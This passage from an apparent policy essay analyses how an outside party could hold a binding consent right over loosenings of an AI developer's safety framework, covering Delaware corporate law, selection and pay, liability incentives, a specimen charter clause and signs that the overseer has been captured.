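A pair is useful when its members make different mistakes, and choosing two kinds of organisation does not guarantee this. An evaluator and a trust that both worked from Anthropic's account of version 3.0 would have started out unaware of the same 27 changes. Two bodies that both hoped for a role under the new policy would have shared a bias. Trustees who simply adopted the evaluator's recommendation would have added no judgement of their own. Some overlap is unavoidable, because trustees need technical facts from somebody. They can reduce it by having their own staff compare the full texts, getting a second opinion on the most important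 claim, and writing down a provisional view before they see the evaluator's recommendation.

For version 3.0, the evaluator could have asked for proof that Level 4 security was unattainable, and the trustees could have asked what the public would get in return for the pause. Anthropic might then have made a narrower request, perhaps keeping the pause for new biological weapons or accepting the minimum staffing that Williams and Freund suggest. The model leaves out this kind of result because it counts only approvals and refusals. Rosenbacke and colleagues think such changes are the best sign of real control. They would judge an overseer more by how many decisions changed after a challenge than by how often it stopped something.

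## Appointing the outside party

A consent rule takes a decision away from the people who normally run the company, so it needs a legal basis that they can't withdraw by themselves. For Anthropic and OpenAI's business, both Delaware corporations, a drafter would start with section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. Under that section, the board manages the company's affairs unless the corporation law or the company's charter provides otherwise. A charter can give some of the board's powers to other people. A company can give an outside party a say in five main ways, and it could escape each of them differently.

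| Legal form | How the company could escape it |
|---|---|
| Policy statement | The board votes to change the policy |
| Contract | The other side releases the company, or the company breaks the contract and argues about the remedy |
| Charter provision | The board proposes an amendment and stockholders approve it |
| Special share with rights in the charter | The holder agrees, or the company finds a gap, such as a merger |
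| Statute | Legislators repeal or weaken it |

A policy statement is the weakest form, though a board can occasionally be bound by one. The official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) mentions a 2005 case about News Corporation, whose stockholders had relied on a board policy when they voted to move the company to Delaware. A policy could be enforceable in those circumstances. People whom an AI model might harm would struggle to make the same argument, because they have given the developer nothing in return for its framework.

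### The Moelis case and section 122(18)

Until 2024 it was unclear how far a Delaware company could grant veto rights by contract. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed that its board would get the founder's written consent before taking certain actions. Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) counts 18 categories of these actions, including borrowing, issuing stock and paying dividends. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, held that the founder's approval rights conflicted with section 141(a) and belonged in the charter.

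Legislators changed the law within five months. The new section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, lets a company make contracts with current or prospective stockholders in that capacity. The company can agree to "require the approval or consent of 1 or more persons or bodies" before it takes specified actions. It must get something in return, but the board sets the minimum. A term is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it even in a charter. From 1 August 2024, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* applied the change to existing contracts, but not to lawsuits already under way.

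The Moelis case therefore continued under the old law, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision without ruling on whether the founder's rights were valid. According to Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the court reasoned that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so they were at worst voidable. The pension fund had sued almost nine years after the signing and missed a three-year limit. An investor challenging an AI consent contract on the same ground would probably face a similar limit.

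### Can someone who owns no shares hold the right?

The wording of section 122(18) suggests that a company can give an outside party the right to consent, as long as it makes the contract with a stockholder. The "persons or bodies" whose consent the contract requires "may include" stockholders and directors, which implies that they don't have to be either. A foundation that owned Anthropic shares could therefore sign an agreement requiring the consent of a separate panel. No court appears to have decided this point. The panel should sign too, with its own right to enforce the agreement, because otherwise the foundation and the company could agree to cancel it.

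Giving the panel a token share is riskier, though it looks simpler. In April 2026, in *Masimo Corp. v. Kiani*, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered an employment agreement between a medical-technology company and its founder, Joe Kiani. The company needed three-quarters of the board to dismiss Kiani for cause, and had to make a huge payment if he lost the chairmanship. The court treated the contract as a stockholder agreement because of its effect on control, regardless of its title. Ervine (2026), in *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement*, reports a law firm's conclusion that courts will read section 122(18) broadly. But the court relied partly on Kiani's control of the company and did not fully settle what it means to contract as a stockholder. If METR bought one share the day before signing, a judge looking at the substance might decide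 that it had signed as an evaluator rather than as a stockholder.

The company could also contract directly with an outsider under its general power to make contracts, section 122(13). The official summary says companies can still use that power for consent terms. Unlike section 122(18), section 122(13) doesn't override the board's authority under section 141(a), so a judge might ask, as in Moelis, whether the contract was an ordinary commercial deal or an arrangement for governing the company. A contract with an evaluator looks commercial because the evaluator is an outsider working for a fee, but it also looks like governance because its purpose would be to restrain the board, probably for years.

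Even a valid stockholder contract can be hard to enforce. Section 122(18) allows remedies only against the company, not its directors, who still owe duties to the company and its stockholders when deciding whether to perform or break the contract. They might decide that an early launch is worth more than any damages, and an outside panel would have no financial loss for a court to compensate. The panel would need a court order blocking the change, which a judge could refuse on grounds of fairness.

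OpenAI's directors would have less excuse than Anthropic's for such a breach, because OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) bars them from considering investors' interests on safety questions.

The contract should also specify who hears disputes. Duane Morris' *Arbitrating Internal Affairs Disputes* (2026) describes an August ruling that sent a governance dispute to private arbitrators under a 1998 stockholder agreement. Arbitration can be quick, but the public might never learn that a company had tried to ignore a refusal. The parties could choose the Court of Chancery and ask for a fast hearing, or require the arbitrators to publish their decision.

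### Putting the right in the charter

A charter provision avoids most of the doubts about contracts, because section 141(a) expressly allows it. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors, reports the view that Moelis could have got most of what he wanted through the charter or new preferred stock. A company files its charter with the state, so outsiders can read it. But stockholders can amend the charter, and at Anthropic the founders have a majority of the general vote.

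A special share adds the protection of a separate class vote. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* lets a company issue a class of stock with whatever special rights its charter states. The drafter still has to keep the company from avoiding the consent right by restructuring. OpenAI's agreement with California protects the charity's special class against harmful amendments "by way of merger or otherwise". A consent right needs the same words, and should also cover moving the company to another state or transferring the models to a subsidiary.

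A single willing company should use a special share, and rely on a stockholder contract until its stockholders can vote on the share. A statute would take longer but could cover every developer, wherever it is incorporated.

### Selection, tenure and pay

The company shouldn't choose the outside party on its own. Outside nominators could name three qualified candidates, the company could strike out one, and one of the other two could be chosen by lottery. This procedure protects the company from one intolerable choice and stops a candidate from winning the job by seeming agreeable. Commercial arbitrators are often picked from lists in a similar way.

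The party should serve a single term of perhaps six years. A retired judge could remove it early for incapacity, serious misconduct, a hidden conflict of interest or repeated missed deadlines, but never for refusing consent. If METR is chosen, it should also have guaranteed access to models and staff. Otherwise Anthropic could leave METR in office and show it nothing. A named deputy should be ready to step in, so that a vacancy doesn't freeze the framework for months.

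An escrow agent, who holds money under fixed instructions, should pay the outside party on set dates regardless of what the party decides. If the party costs $4 million a year, the company could deposit $12 million at the start and replace what the party spends each year. If the company stops paying after a refusal, the party still has up to three years' money, and the contract can forbid any loosening while a payment is overdue. This would avoid the Oversight Board's problem of a dwindling endowment. Several developers could instead pay into one pooled fund, which would further weaken each company's hold over the party. The Gujarat results support paying centrally.

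### Conflicts, secrecy and deadlines

The party and its members should take no other work, grants or investments from any frontier developer. Accenture would have to choose between this role and its joint business with Anthropic, and an insurer would have to stop selling the company other policies. The terms of OpenAI's reorganisation require a milder separation, which lets some directors sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, stay off the company's board.

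A two-year wait before members could join an AI company would help with evaluators, whose staff often move to these companies. But California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a lawful job, so the requirement might be unenforceable in the state where it matters most. Paying members during the wait would encourage them to honour it, but a statute would be more reliable.

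Some evidence about weapons or cyberattacks will be classified, and the government decides who may see it. An administration that disliked a panel could withhold clearances. At least two members should have clearance, and a member who loses it should lose access to the classified evidence but stay on the panel. After hearing from the company, the panel itself should decide what to leave out of its published reasons, and an outsider with clearance should settle any disputes within a week. The panel would then avoid the heavy redactions METR had to accept at Anthropic.

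Forty-five days is a reasonable deadline for an ordinary request, counted from the day the company supplies the evidence. If the party doesn't answer, the old rule stays in force, so a negligent party could block every request by not responding. The deputy should therefore take over after two missed deadlines in a year. In an emergency, such as when a safeguard creates a security hole, the company could make a temporary change immediately and seek consent within 30 days.

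The published reasons should state which tests the party repeated, what it couldn't check, whether anyone dissented, and how the company changed its request. They matter most for trustees, who could otherwise adopt an adviser's recommendation without showing that they had considered it themselves.

### What the party should be liable for

A liability clause can easily bias the decision. The earlier formula for the cut-off was (*D* + *W*) / (*C* + *W*). Fixed payment makes *D*, the income lost by refusing, zero, and the clause's drafter controls *C*, the loss from a bad consent, and *W*, the loss from refusing a safe change.

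If the company promises to cover the party's losses from a bad consent but can still sue it for $10 million over a wrongful refusal, *C* is zero, the cut-off is 100%, and the party consents to everything. If the company instead gives up its claims over refusals but leaves the party liable for $50 million over a bad consent, the cut-off is zero and the party refuses everything with any risk. If the drafter removes both liabilities for honest decisions, the party has no financial reason to prefer consent or refusal. A fine for skipping a required test still punishes carelessness, and it keeps this balance because the party owes it whether it consents or refuses.

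The company can waive its own right to sue the outside party, but not the rights of people a model injures. Only a statute could give the outside party immunity from those people's claims, and legislators might reasonably hesitate to limit whom victims can sue. Until one passes, the pooled fund should buy insurance for those claims and for legal costs. The usual corporate indemnity in Delaware covers a company's directors, officers, employees and agents. The outside party should be none of these, so its contract has to provide for indemnity explicitly.

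The outside party could face substantial legal costs even if it wins in court. Reed Smith describes a $700 million lawsuit over Alcon's growing control of the biotechnology company Aurion. Alcon, an investor, held preferred stock, board seats and consent rights over major decisions. The Court of Chancery dismissed the whole case in June 2026. A panel that could only block framework changes would have much less power than Alcon had, but a stockholder who lost money on a delayed launch might still sue it.

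The indemnity and the insurance should not cover fraud, a concealed conflict of interest, the sale of secrets or the deliberate skipping of a required step. The AI company should not be able to use the outside party's consent as a defense in court, because that defense would give it a new reason to seek out a lenient party.

### What no term can fix

A contract with CAISI can't stop the president from replacing its director, because that power comes from public law. A contract also can't give an insurer enough money to bear most of the loss from a catastrophe. A strict ban on ties to AI companies would exclude an industry body's own members and leave an independent panel that the industry paid for.

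Funding can pay for specialists, but it can't quickly increase their number. The few people who can judge a claim about automated AI research will still know one another socially, and disclosing those ties only lets readers take them into account. Trustees with a narrow legal duty may still give way to an argument about the company's survival, as Reuters' trustees did.

### A specimen clause

This draft could go into a charter or, with small changes, a stockholder contract.

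> The Company shall not adopt or apply any Loosening of the Safety Framework unless the Consenting Party has first agreed in writing and published its reasons. A Loosening is any change, however described, that permits conduct the last accepted text forbade. The Consenting Party shall decide within 45 days of receiving the evidence it reasonably requests, and its silence does not count as consent. The Consenting Party shall refuse any change it believes would materially raise the risk of severe harm. Its fee shall not depend on its decision. A court may order the Company to comply with this clause without requiring proof of loss. The Company may not amend or end this clause, by merger or otherwise, without the Consenting Party's agreement.

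- "Adopt or apply" covers a company that leaves the text alone but tests less thoroughly in practice.
- "Safety Framework" needs a schedule listing every document it includes.
- "First agreed in writing and published its reasons" prevents a launch under looser rules while the public waits for an explanation.
- "However described" makes the company's label irrelevant, and "the last accepted text" stops small unapproved changes from shifting the baseline.
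- "The evidence it reasonably requests" stops the company from running down the clock by withholding results. "Reasonably" lets a judge end a fishing expedition.
- "Silence is not consent" keeps the old rule in force if the party misses the deadline.
- "Believes would materially raise the risk" gives the party a narrower duty than the company's own mission. "Materially" leaves room for trivial increases. "Believes" makes an honest refusal hard to attack, but it also makes a lax consent hard to attack, so the full agreement should list tests the party must run first.
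- "Its fee shall not depend on its decision" removes the reward for consenting, though only the escrow account protects the party from a company that stops paying.
- "Without proof of loss" answers the objection that the party has suffered no financial damage. A Delaware judge would give the phrase weight but could still refuse the order.
- "By merger or otherwise" borrows the protection in OpenAI's charter.

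### Warning signs after the appointment

Several years without a refusal should prompt questions, but how much it means depends on the requests. Suppose the party decides 20 requests in four years. If each had a 20% chance of deserving refusal and the party judged them all properly, the chance of no refusals would be about 1%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be about 36%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported one critic's view that the OpenAI charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The charity's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, so there was some evidence, but a single crisis is a weak guide to how a body handles routine requests. Withdrawn and amended requests are better evidence of that.

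The outside party's written reasons may get shorter simply because routine cases pile up, so their length is a crude measure of its scrutiny. It's more worrying if the party repeats fewer of the company's tests each year, or if its explanations start to follow the company's requests almost word for word. Readers can check for both in the published decisions.

The outside party should publish a yearly count of staff who left for AI companies, including how many had handled requests from the company they joined. One departure means little in a small field, but if three of the five people who handled a company's requests join it within two years, the nominators should ask for another team to review those decisions.

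Loosenings that the company labels as clarifications are the hardest sign to spot, because the company never asks the outside party to consent to them. If the share of edits labelled as clarifications rises from a third to two-thirds, the framework may have matured, or the company's lawyers may be using the label to avoid review. Once a year, someone who works for neither side should compare the current text with the last version the party accepted and classify a sample of the changes without seeing the company's labels. Any loosening this person finds should not apply until the party agrees to it.
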